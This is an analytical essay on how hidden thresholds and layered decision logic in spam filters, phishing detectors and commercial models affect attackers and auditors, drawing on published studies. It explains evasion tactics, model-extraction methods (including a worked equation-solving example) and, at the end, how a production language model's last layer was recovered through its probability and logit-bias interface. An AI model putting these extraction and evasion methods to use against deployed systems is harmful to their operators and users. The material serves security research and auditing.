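# Closed and invisible machine-learning systems: what hidden logic, hidden thresholds and varying answers do to attackers and auditors

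## What makes a machine-learning system closed or invisible

Machine learning is a way of making software that works out its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Email providers use it to filter spam, lenders to score applicants, payment companies to catch fraud, and chatbot makers to screen what people type. The people affected can rarely look inside these systems, and sometimes don't know that one was used on them. This matters as much to people trying to check such a system as to people trying to beat it.

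Suppose a shop emails a newsletter to its customers and Gmail puts it in the spam folder. In a spam filter, the model is the part that learned from examples. It gives each message a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the message is spam. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, gives the example of two messages that score 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first, even though the model hasn't changed. If the newsletter scored 0.51 and its readers had asked for it, the lower threshold produced a false positive, a legitimate input that the system treats as a violation. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives but lets more spam through, so the right setting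 depends on which mistake does more harm.

A customer who opens the spam folder will see a warning at the top of the message that explains why it is there, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, but the shop can't open that folder. The shop can sign up for Google's sender statistics, but these can mislead. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that the "spam rate" covers messages that reached the inbox and that recipients then marked as spam by hand. Mail that Gmail filtered by itself barely counts. A sender's rate can therefore drop from high to zero because Gmail has started sending the mail to spam, where few people will report it, and the shop's owner could easily take the drop for good news. The figures also arrive late (typically within 24 hours, sometimes longer), and a small shop may get none, since Google withholds data on days with little mail. Microsoft, in advice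 to its own customers, notes that Google doesn't publish the minimum, and estimates from experience that it is around 100 messages a day to different Gmail users.

The shop could also experiment by mailing variants of the newsletter to a Gmail account of its own and checking where each one lands. Each message is a query, an input sent to see what the system does. The results might not hold for customers' accounts, because a recipient's past spam reports affect where later mail from the same sender goes.

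### Open, closed and invisible

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by university researchers and industry security staff, proposed names for these situations. An open system has publicly available source code. Examples include OpenPilot, a program for automated driving, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A closed system is proprietary. People can use it but cannot inspect its code or components, although it is open to its own developers. Google Translate is closed and free to use. Clarifai, which sells machine learning as an online service, is closed and restricted, because a fee or a cap on queries limits its use.

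(Debates about releasing AI models use "closed" in a stricter sense. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reserves "fully closed" for systems whose components nobody outside the developer can reach, and at the extreme only a select group inside the company knows that the system exists.)

With both open and closed systems, the user typically chooses the input and sees the output. For example, someone who types a sentence into Google Translate sees the translation. An invisible system hides this connection between input and output from some of the people involved. High-privilege users, such as developers and system administrators, control and configure the system. Low-privilege users, such as employees and customers, do the things the system acts on, but its operation isn't apparent to them. They may get some feedback, but other systems may have influenced it, or it may come after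 a long and unpredictable delay. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, low-privilege users may not know whether something happened, when or why it happened, or what changed.

The shop can't tell whether Gmail is filtering its newsletter, when the filtering began, what caused it or how much of its mail is affected. Sales from the newsletter fall, but perhaps customers just got bored with it. If Gmail did start filtering, a dashboard that lags by a day won't show the hour it began. The cause could be the wording, a fault in the records that prove who sent the message, or complaints about an earlier mailing. The change might affect only this mailing or the reputation of the shop's whole internet domain, which Google rates on a scale from Bad to High.

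The split in privileges is clearer in Microsoft 365, the office suite, because a company's own administrators configure its mail filter. Microsoft describes the filtering technology as proprietary, so the system is closed even to administrators, but they decide what happens to a message after the filter classifies it. Ordinary spam goes to the Junk folder by default, but administrators can instead choose an option that "silently deletes" the message and its attachments. Employees then have no folder to check, and presumably the sender isn't notified either.

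Whether a system is invisible depends on who is observing it. A company could run a spam filter whose code is entirely public, and a stranger writing to that company would still not know what became of the message. An observer's access can also change. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work at a conference in February 2023, their slides described some systems as invisible to their users "and, hence, to real attackers". That inference is a bit hasty. One of their own case studies concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. They class it as closed and invisible to the attacker, but a footnote explains that an attacker can get slow feedback by paying for a subscription and checking whether a page eventually ends up on the product's blocklist.

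They also write that most real machine-learning systems are invisible or closed. They give no count, and systems that outsiders can't see would be hard to count. But several of them work for companies that run such systems, and the rest of the literature covered here contains no evidence against the claim.

### The model and the system around it

A working system has more parts than the model and threshold in the spam lesson. Before an input reaches the model, other code may resize an image or pick out the features the model needs. After the model produces its score, further code may combine that score with others and choose a response. Some inputs never reach a model. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in network intrusion detection, traffic that matches a known signature typically takes a separate path with no machine learning. The decision logic is everything that turns an input into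 a consequence, including models, rules, account history, thresholds and human review.

Anyone with a Microsoft 365 mailbox can see traces of this in the message header, the technical lines sent with each email. Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* lists separate codes for messages that skipped filtering because the sender was on the user's safe list, messages from senders on the user's blocked list, and messages that an administrator's rule marked as spam before the filter ran. In all three cases, a list or rule determined the result instead of the spam filter's judgement of the content. Bulk mail has a separate score with its own threshold. Palisade's *Provider deliverability · Microsoft 365 / Exchange Online*, a vendor's guide for senders, gives the default as 7, compared with 6 and 5 in two stricter presets, so the same campaign can reach the inbox at one company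 and the Junk folder at another.

The parts of a system around its models may matter more for security than the models themselves. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines deployed systems with millions of users, to which the team had full access. The vulnerabilities they found often came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. This is one team's experience inside one organisation, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere. But an attack can succeed even when the model makes no mistake. In one that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the preprocessing step turned an image into a different image, which the model then labelled correctly.

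An outsider usually can't tell these cases apart. Pajola and Conti found that certain changes to the characters in a text made Google Translate mistranslate it. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a researcher cannot tell whether the bug was in the preprocessing or in the model. Facebook's spam defences present the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have several layers, each with its own logic.

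### A ladder of feedback

What an outsider can learn about a system depends on how much feedback they get after each input. The table is ordered from most feedback to least.

| Feedback | What the person can observe | A familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Code, parameters and intermediate computations | GPT-2, for anyone who downloads it |
| Scores | A number for each input | Microsoft 365's spam score, for a recipient who opens the message header |
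| Decisions only | The outcome for each input | Gmail's spam folder, for the recipient |
| Delayed or indirect consequences | Late, aggregate or ambiguous signs | Gmail's filter, for a sender using Postmaster Tools |
| Nothing | No sign that anything happened | Microsoft 365 with silent deletion switched on, for the sender |

Gmail and Microsoft 365 both appear twice because the ladder ranks people's positions, and one product can offer several. At a company that runs its mail on Google's service, an administrator with the right privilege has yet another position and can use Google's *Spam filter report* to see where suspicious messages ended up. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) likewise classifies investigators by what they can obtain, not by their job, since the same party may have different access in different incidents.

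Even if an operator gives up secrecy and discloses a model's full internals, people may still not understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), drawing on Burrell's 2016 work, treats opacity as depending on the user as well as the system. A competent engineer may be unable to follow a model because it has too many weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a company that retrains its model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it.

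Even a spam score shown in a message's header may not be the model's own output. Microsoft counts a score of 5 or 6 as spam and 7 to 9 as high-confidence spam, but by default the system also assigns a 6 to any bulk message that reaches the bulk threshold, and an administrator's rule can set the score directly. Kyalo (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a question on the company's forum, called the scoring "probabilistic and context-aware, not deterministic" and added that minor differences in content or routing can change the result. Microsoft reserves other header fields for its anti-spam team and doesn't document them.

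Much of the research literature reduces the levels of access in the table to colour labels. Black-box access means being able to send inputs and see outputs, but not see inside the system. It covers both score access, where each query returns a number, and decision-only access, where each query returns just the outcome. The difference matters greatly to someone searching for a threshold, yet Apruzzese and colleagues found that most attack papers described the output only as "a probability". The bottom two rows of the table offer less than black-box access, since no output reliably comes back.

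White-box access means being able to inspect the model's parameters and internal computation, but possibly little else. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) puts code, documentation and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, so an auditor could in principle have every weight but not the code that applies the threshold. The meaning of "gray-box" access varies more between papers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it means a partial view of the system's operations, such as the probabilities a language model uses to pick its next word. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, it means logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, without the model's internals. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that researchers drop the box terms and specify what the attacker knows about each component. That seems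 right, though the terms are clearly still in use.

### Who has to work from outside

An attacker wants to get a forbidden input past the system, or to copy the system. An auditor works outside the operator's control and tests whether the system does what the operator claims and treats people fairly. A person the system makes a decision about may care only about that decision. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) gives the example of a loan applicant rejected by a credit-scoring algorithm. She can't easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances next time, let alone prove that the system discriminates against her.

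Auditors often see little more of a system than applicants do. Outside researchers commonly rely on black-box interaction, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), and companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and model designs as they compete, with partial exceptions such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers of the most advanced AI systems decide what access third parties get.

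Without the internals, all of these people can observe only inputs and what follows from them. They differ in how much of this evidence they can collect and how much they need. An attacker can try many variants and may need only one to get through, but still needs responses to learn from, because Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when the attackers knew every component of the system. An auditor who suspects that a lender treats two groups differently needs many comparable applications and a dependable record of each outcome. The applicant has only her own case and can't find out how the lender would have treated her with a different postcode.

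The same concealment can therefore affect these people very differently. A hidden threshold might only slow down an attacker with a thousand accounts, but leave the applicant with no way to work out what it is. Silent filtering keeps both the spammer and the shop with the newsletter from learning that their messages were filtered. A common argument for secrecy is that it keeps attackers out. Critics call this security through obscurity, which means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a defence works. To judge the argument, one has to consider each hidden part of the system separately and ask whether it hinders the people trying to beat the system more than the people trying to check it.

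## How layered systems hide which part made a decision

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam defences as four layers, all of which a post must get past. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so the description comes from inside the company. It contains no error rates, and Meta may have rearranged the layers since.

### Facebook's four layers

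Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with text that tempts people to click a link. The first layer, automation, checks whether a script or bot is performing the action. It checks reading as well as posting, even by visitors who haven't logged in, and stops people who send many queries in a short time.

The second layer, access, checks whether the spammer gained the ability to post by legitimate means. Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. Some attackers use fake advertiser accounts or stolen access tokens (digital keys that let software act for a user).

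The third layer, activity, checks whom the account interacts with, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it acts. Spammers tend to stand out here because most people don't buy fake Ray-Bans, so a single spam post earns very little and a professional has to post a lot. Someone who posted rarely and carefully imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that this layer will miss such people, because the effort would seldom be profitable, so few spammers will bother.

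Only the fourth layer, application, examines the content itself, for things such as nudity, hate speech and gun sales. This layer includes the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. Few events reach this layer, according to the slides that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023, and if the earlier layers work well, most of the violations that reach it are small-scale and come from real users.

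The layers also pass signals to one another. A fake-account detector in the access layer may give an account a score that is suspicious but not high enough to justify blocking it. Facebook can then let the account in but lower its rate limit, the number of actions it may take in a given time. If the account later hits that limit, the activity layer stops it, but only because of the access layer's earlier score. Even an engineer with the full records could reasonably name either layer as the cause.

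When a layer judges an action malicious, a separate response layer decides what to do. It can ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots) or wait and see. A CAPTCHA presumably suggests suspected automation, but a verdict in any layer could lead to a post's removal. The same post may also get different responses at different times, for reasons outside the sender's control.

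### Fifteen explanations for one block

In a simplified model where each of the four layers either passes or fails a post, and no signals travel between layers, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of passes and failures. The post goes through only if all four layers pass it, so a blocked sender learns only that one of the other 15 patterns occurred.

If the spammer thought all 16 patterns equally likely, a pass would provide log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, where one bit halves the possibilities. A block would provide log₂ (16/15), or about 0.09 bits. Real spammers have better guesses (someone running a crude script will suspect the automation layer first), but the imbalance is large enough to remain even with some prior knowledge.

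Experimenting by fixing one thing at a time works only if exactly one layer failed, which is true of 4 of the 15 patterns. Suppose the post fails two layers, access because of a fake account and application because of the picture. The spammer swaps the picture for a harmless one, gets blocked again because of the account, and concludes that the picture wasn't the problem. The spammer then posts the original picture from a better account, and Facebook blocks that too. Neither change has a visible effect, even though each fixes a real fault.

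The spammer can also change everything at once, with a new account, a slower pace and a different picture. This takes more work, but if the post goes through, it doesn't matter which change was necessary. (Facebook may still act on the post later.) Changing everything at once doesn't help somebody investigating a wrongful block, because they need to find out which part of the system went wrong.

### How phishers got past a commercial detector

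A layered system is still easy to beat if simple tricks get past every layer. To find out which tricks real attackers use, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company that sells a phishing detector.

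They were looking for signs of gradient-based attacks, which dominate the research. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would move the model's score, so an attacker who can compute it knows which changes to make. Computing it exactly requires the model's internals, but an attacker can approximate it from the model's outputs, either directly or by using them to build a good enough copy of the model.

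The company's detector combines several image classifiers. One identifies logos, another compares the page's appearance with that of genuine sites, and another looks for login forms. The system turns their results into a single phishing score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with doubtful scores to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. For the 40 most commonly imitated web domains, 9,174 inputs got doubtful scores. Two of the paper's authors went through 4,600 screenshots of these before they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. They attributed the doubtful scores of the other 4,500 to the pages being unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as a site with a new logo.

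| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate or overlaid forms and images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name. Several of these tactics stop software from reading text in an image, which phishers have been doing for decades. None of them requires knowledge of the model.

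However, the sample contains only pages that the detector found doubtful. If a trick worked so well that the detector confidently passed the page, no analyst received the page and the study couldn't count it. The study also missed failed tricks on pages that the detector confidently blocked. The table therefore shows which tricks left the detector in doubt, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

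The selection of pages is also a problem, because the two inspectors chose them by eye and gradient-based changes to an image are typically too small for a person to notice. A phishing page with such a change could have been among the 4,500 they set aside. They concede that they can't prove how an attacker made any given page without asking the attacker. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and have some success, but rather poor evidence that sophisticated ones are absent, so I would make a weaker claim than the paper's title does.

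### What an attack costs

Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. A 2021 contest let Apruzzese and colleagues compare that measure with the time people spent. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that they looked the same on screen but scored below 0.1 on each of seven detectors. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions, then by fewest queries. Four teams achieved a perfect result within the contest's 42 days.

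| Place | Queries | What the record shows about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Submissions from day 17 to day 42, probably automated |

Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors took 70 queries. The winners used the equivalent of fewer than five such rounds, and the fourth team used more than 140. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth team's queries probably took little human effort. The third-placed contestant finished a month before the winners. If everyone worked from the first day to their last submission, the winners spent 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed contestant's 12. The paper gives a ratio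 of eight, but any such ratio is crude because nobody recorded the hours.

The low query counts were also partly due to the contest's public leaderboard. From day 12, everyone could see that 608 queries was the total to beat. The winners later wrote that they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea after seeing the leader on 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that account because the winners made their first submission ten days before the 343 appeared, and submitted nine pages that beat every detector only seven hours after it appeared. Either way, the winners had a reason to save queries, and a criminal might not have the same reason.

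Unlike Facebook's spammers, contestants could also query each detector separately and see its score, so they always knew which one had caught a page. If the organisers had reported only whether a page beat all seven detectors, a failure would have fitted 127 of the 128 possible combinations of detectors catching or missing the page.

Sending many queries is riskier for an attacker when the system monitors them. The contest allowed unlimited queries, but on Facebook a burst of 9,982 automated queries would probably not get past the first layer. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested a small version of this idea by attacking an image classifier with a method that needs only the model's scores. Against a version trained to resist attacks, the method succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 72 queries on average. With an added monitor that remembered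 the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one was suspiciously similar, the attack succeeded in 13 trials and the monitor stopped it in the other 87.

An attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries could exceed the monitor's memory and succeed almost every time. But the attacker would have to pay for the extra queries and guess the memory's length, and guessing too low would set off the alarm. The experiment had one user and one small model. A real service has many users at once, and attackers can share the work among several accounts, so 87 out of 100 probably overstates how well the monitor would work there.

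A layered defence can also fail outright. In the previous year's contest, which concerned malware, the winning defence combined known signatures, machine learning and a component for catching people who probed it with queries. Apruzzese and colleagues report that it stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all their samples past every detector with a simple, well-known trick.

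### Attacks on deployed detectors since 2022

More recent evidence suggests that many phishers try to keep their pages away from the model rather than fool it. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites. Of these, 600 blocked visitors from listed internet addresses, many of them belonging to security companies, cloud providers, search engines and universities. A scanner at a listed address gets an error message or a harmless site instead of the fake bank page that a victim sees. They also found 140 kits that copied the page to a new random address so that a blocklist entry for the old one would be useless.

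Most of this evasion is not very inventive. Identical files for turning visitors away appeared in 126 kits, and 284 kits had no evasion mechanism. However, the kits date from 2020 to 2023 and came from a public repository and a security company's feed, so somebody had already found them. Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. The study of doubtful screenshots has much the same gap.

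*PhishLumos* (2025) supports the general finding with newer data. Analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team verified its phishing addresses between January 2023 and March 2025, but automated tools that tried to fetch them often received no phishing content. A detector that judges a page by its logo is of little use when it receives an error message instead, however accurate its classifiers are.

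Email gives attackers less control over who sees the message, so they disguise the contents. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for ten kinds of disguise in 386 verified phishing emails and compared them with the scores from a spam filter. Placing text inside an image was associated with evasion, as was one way of encoding the message. Badly formed page code was associated with higher spam scores, so at least one disguise may backfire. These are correlations from one filter configuration. The researchers had each message and its score, which is far more information than a blocked sender gets, but their statistical model explained just under half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.486).

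Gmail's attachment scanner provides the clearest recent reason to worry about gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at Google and Google DeepMind, describes the scanner's three stages. First, a fast check looks for known malware. If it finds none, a model called Magika helps to identify the file type and send the file to a suitable specialist scanner, such as one for PDFs. That scanner then examines the file slowly and carefully.

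Google had published Magika with the same parameters it used in Gmail. The team used gradients to find tiny changes that made the model misidentify files. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and the files still worked afterwards. A misidentified file then went to the wrong scanner, which could work as designed and still miss the malware because it wasn't built for that kind of file. To an outsider, the result would look the same as a failure of the right scanner.

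The 90% figure is for fooling Magika, but getting malware through all of Gmail was harder. The team did it as a proof of concept, using a sample that popular antivirus programs already missed. They also had to get around other checks, in a way that could make a recipient's computer less likely to open the file. They inferred some of these checks from how Gmail treated test files, and the paper says only that Gmail "likely" uses them. Google has since deployed a defence, and in tests against it a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

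Nasr and colleagues present this as a setting where a real attacker ought to use gradients, but they don't report that anyone has. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against network intrusion detection systems. It cites earlier work led by Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support. An attack that nobody noticed would also leave no such evidence.

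### The auditor's version of the problem

Suppose a charity's donation page ends up on the phishing detector's blocklist. The logo classifier may have confused the charity with a bank, the form detector may have misread the page, or the system may have weighted the two results badly. The threshold may be too low. Or a doubtful score may have sent the page to an analyst, who made a mistake. The charity and an auditor acting for it see the same thing in every case, but each fault needs a different remedy. Retraining a classifier won't help if the analysts are working from bad instructions.

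Layers also make the system harder to test from outside. Say an auditor wants to know whether Facebook's hate-speech classifier treats two dialects equally, and posts hundreds of matched sentences from new accounts. The first three layers are there to stop new accounts that post similar things in quick succession, so the auditor may end up measuring Facebook's defences against bots rather than the classifier. Posting slowly from established accounts would avoid some of this, but the sample would be much smaller. The tests could also interfere with one another, since an early post that raises suspicion may lower the account's rate limit and cause a later post to fail.

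Overall error rates can also hide faults. Suppose that out of every 100 legitimate posts from group A, the account check wrongly blocks four and the content classifier one. For group B, these numbers are reversed. An outside auditor counts five wrongful blocks per 100 for both groups, although both components treat the groups very unequally. If the company then improves only the account check, group A benefits far more than group B, and a disparity appears with no apparent cause.

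Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish high-level diagrams of their systems, as their paper does for Facebook. A diagram would show an auditor which components might have caused an error. To trace a particular error, the auditor would also need the operator's record of which component acted on the post and what signals it had received from the others. Even then, a post that failed because of a lowered rate limit would have two causes, and somebody would have to decide which to call the error.

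## How hidden decision logic is reconstructed from outside

Operators rarely share records of which component acted, but outsiders have worked out parts of closed systems and occasionally whole models. How much they recovered depended mostly on whether the operator exposed a copy of the model, its scores, its decisions, or only a list of past cases.

### Models shipped to the user's device

Google Chrome checks the pages people visit for signs of phishing. Part of this check runs on the user's computer, so Google has to send the model to every Chrome user, including phishers. Liang, Su and colleagues extracted the model in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016).

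The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Each rule had a weight, positive for signs of phishing and negative for signs of a legitimate page. The filter added up the weights of the rules that a page matched and converted the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A total of 0 gave a score of 0.5, which was also the threshold. One rule had a weight of 2.52, enough by itself to raise a page's score from 0.5 to 0.93. Another had a weight of −1.27, so a page that matched only these two rules would score 0.78.

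Liang and colleagues read the weights from the computer's memory while the browser ran. The features used in the rules, such as particular words, were harder to get because Google had hashed them. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back, so the team hashed a large collection of likely words and checked which results matched. They decoded 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 1,807 complete rules. Only 127 rules stayed entirely hidden. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter.

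Before blocking a page that scored 0.5 or more, Chrome asked Google's servers, which outsiders couldn't inspect, to check the page's address. The altered pages never reached this second check because they scored below 0.5 on the device.

Google later added a second model, which classifies a page from a small screenshot. Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), also copied this model out of the computer's memory. They converted it into a form that let them compute gradients, which they used to make small changes to 135 phishing pages the model had caught. The model then missed all 135, although two simple defences caught most of them.

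The screenshot model gives one score for harmless pages and 18 scores for different types of phishing. Google had hashed the names of the types, and Miao and colleagues could only guess that they stood for commonly imitated companies, such as Amazon and Netflix. The hashing didn't affect the attack, since gradients can be computed without the names, but it would hinder an auditor who wanted to know which companies' customers Google was protecting.

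Apple had a similar problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to its servers. The plan used NeuralHash, a model that reduces an image to a short code, so that slightly altered copies get the same code. A developer found the model in Apple's operating system and published a way to rebuild it. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same code. Apple answered that the rebuilt model wasn't the final version, and that a separate check on its servers would catch false matches.

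Apple had also encrypted the list of codes that phones would search for, and extracting the model didn't reveal it. People could test whether NeuralHash confused innocent pictures with one another, but they couldn't check whether the list contained only what Apple said it did, and many of the plan's critics were more worried about the list.

### Scores in an email header

In 2019, Proofpoint's email filter for companies wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then studied the copy to learn what kind of email would score well. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the case as CVE-2019-20634.

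The vulnerability in Proofpoint's filter was that it disclosed its scores during normal operation, whereas most entries in that catalogue describe software doing something its makers never intended. Microsoft 365's header score reveals less because it takes only a few whole-number values. Removing scores altogether could leave an administrator unable to find out why the filter caught a genuine invoice.

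### Solving for a model

With a simple enough model, an attacker who sees scores doesn't need to train a copy and can calculate the original. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this takes. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service.)

Imagine a logistic spam model with two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the message contains a link and 0 if it doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if the message mentions a prize. The model computes a total, t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and turns it into a score p with the same formula as Chrome's filter. The attacker doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b, but can undo the last step, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Three messages produce these results:

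| Link | Prize | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.119 | −2 |
| Yes | No | 0.269 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 0.731 | 1 |

The first message gives b = −2. Adding a link raises the total by 1, so w₁ = 1, and adding a prize raises it by 3, so w₂ = 3. The attacker can then work out, without sending it, that a message with both would have a total of 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 and a score of 0.881. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 scored queries are enough, as long as no query's result could be worked out from the others. This number does not depend on how much data the model was trained on, so a model whose training data was expensive to collect could be copied with a few dozen queries.

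Suppose that the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker sees only decisions. The first two messages pass and the third doesn't. The true model fits these decisions, but so does a model with w₁ = −4, w₂ = 3 and b = −2, which would pass a message with both a link and a prize, while the true model would block it. To get an equation from decisions, the attacker has to find an input on the boundary between pass and block, where the total is 0. This requires inputs that can vary gradually, such as a message's length, and a separate search for each boundary point. Even a perfect search can't recover the scores, because doubling the weights and the constant leaves every decision the same.

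Tramèr and colleagues compared how many queries it takes to copy a model that returns scores and one that returns only decisions. For logistic models that chose between two classes, they needed 41 queries on average with scores, while an earlier method by Lowd and Meek needed about 2,050 with decisions only. A less exact decision-only method, which repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, matched over 99% of the target's decisions after 827 queries. For small neural networks, a copy that was more than 99.9% accurate took an average of 5,410 queries with scores, and one that was about 99% accurate took an average of 108,200 with decisions only.

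An attack can still be inexpensive when hiding the scores makes it take fifty times as many queries. Google then charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries on models that customers offered for sale, so 2,050 decisions would have cost about a dollar at that minimum rate. Hiding scores works better as a defence when each query uses up something more valuable, such as a Facebook account. Rounding the scores was less effective than hiding them. Scores rounded to four or five decimal places were as useful to the attacker as full-precision scores, and even two or three places were much more useful than decisions alone.

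Tramèr and colleagues also reconstructed decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests and have no weights to solve for. BigML, a company that hosted such models, returned a confidence value with each answer, and this value was often different for each end point of the tree. The team could therefore change one input at a time and see when the path changed. They recovered every path in a credit-scoring tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries. Amazon's service sorted numerical inputs into ranges before passing them to the model, and the team found the edges of those ranges by looking for jumps in the output.

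The researchers had trained all of these target models in their own accounts. They could set each input directly and got an immediate answer from a single model. Someone trying to copy a spam filter may not know what its inputs are. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) attacked models using only accept-or-reject answers, but still assumed that the attacker knew the number, type and range of the inputs. In one example, a bot's owner guesses that a CAPTCHA measures how quickly people click, and tries different speeds. If the guess were wrong, the answers would be hard to interpret. Copying a layered system such as Facebook's would probably take far more queries than these experiments used.

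### Rough copies

An attacker who only wants to fool a model can do so with a poor copy of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute model on the target's answers. They computed gradients on the substitute, used them to alter images, and sent the images to the target.

Their main target was a handwritten-digit recognition model that a company called MetaMind had trained automatically on data they uploaded. It returned only the digit it recognised. In one version of the attack, they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, had the target label them, and trained a first substitute on the results. Then they made new images by changing the old ones in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive, had the target label those, and trained again. Each round doubled the set, which reached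 6,400 images after six rounds.

The finished substitute recognised only 67% of digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the images that the team had altered using this substitute. A second substitute, which started from 150 images in a standard test collection, was 81.2% accurate, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using it. In a further experiment with traffic signs, a less accurate substitute did as well as two better ones or slightly outperformed them. The attack depends on whether the substitute's boundaries between classes run in roughly the same directions as the target's, which they can do even if the substitute misclassifies many ordinary images.

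The attack can also work with fewer queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, expanded a random selection of images instead of all of them, and so needed only 800 queries for models hosted by Amazon and Google. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and the Google model 88.94%. Again the researchers had set up the target models themselves, with no other layer in front of them. The changes to the images were also fairly large, although a person could still read the digits.

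A rough copy is less useful to an auditor. Suppose a copy of a lender's model agrees with the original on 95% of applications. If the lender wrongly rejects 3% of applicants from one district, all of those rejections could fall within the 5% where the copy disagrees. To report a rate of unfair treatment, an auditor therefore has to know whether the disagreements are spread evenly.

### One layer of a language model

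Modern language models are much larger than these targets, and nobody has calculated all the parameters of a commercial one from its answers. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models.

A language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers, whose size is called the model's width. Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each response is a list of five scores, but after two suitable queries, every later list is a weighted sum of the first two. Counting the independent lists therefore gives the width. In a test on an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048 however many queries were added. The same lists also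 reveal the model's last layer, but only up to an unknown transformation.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Each feature looks harmless alone, but together they let the team push a few tokens at a time into the top five and recover the full list of scores.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
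|---|---|---|
| ada (width 1,024) | $1 | $4 |
| babbage (width 2,048) | $2 | $12 |
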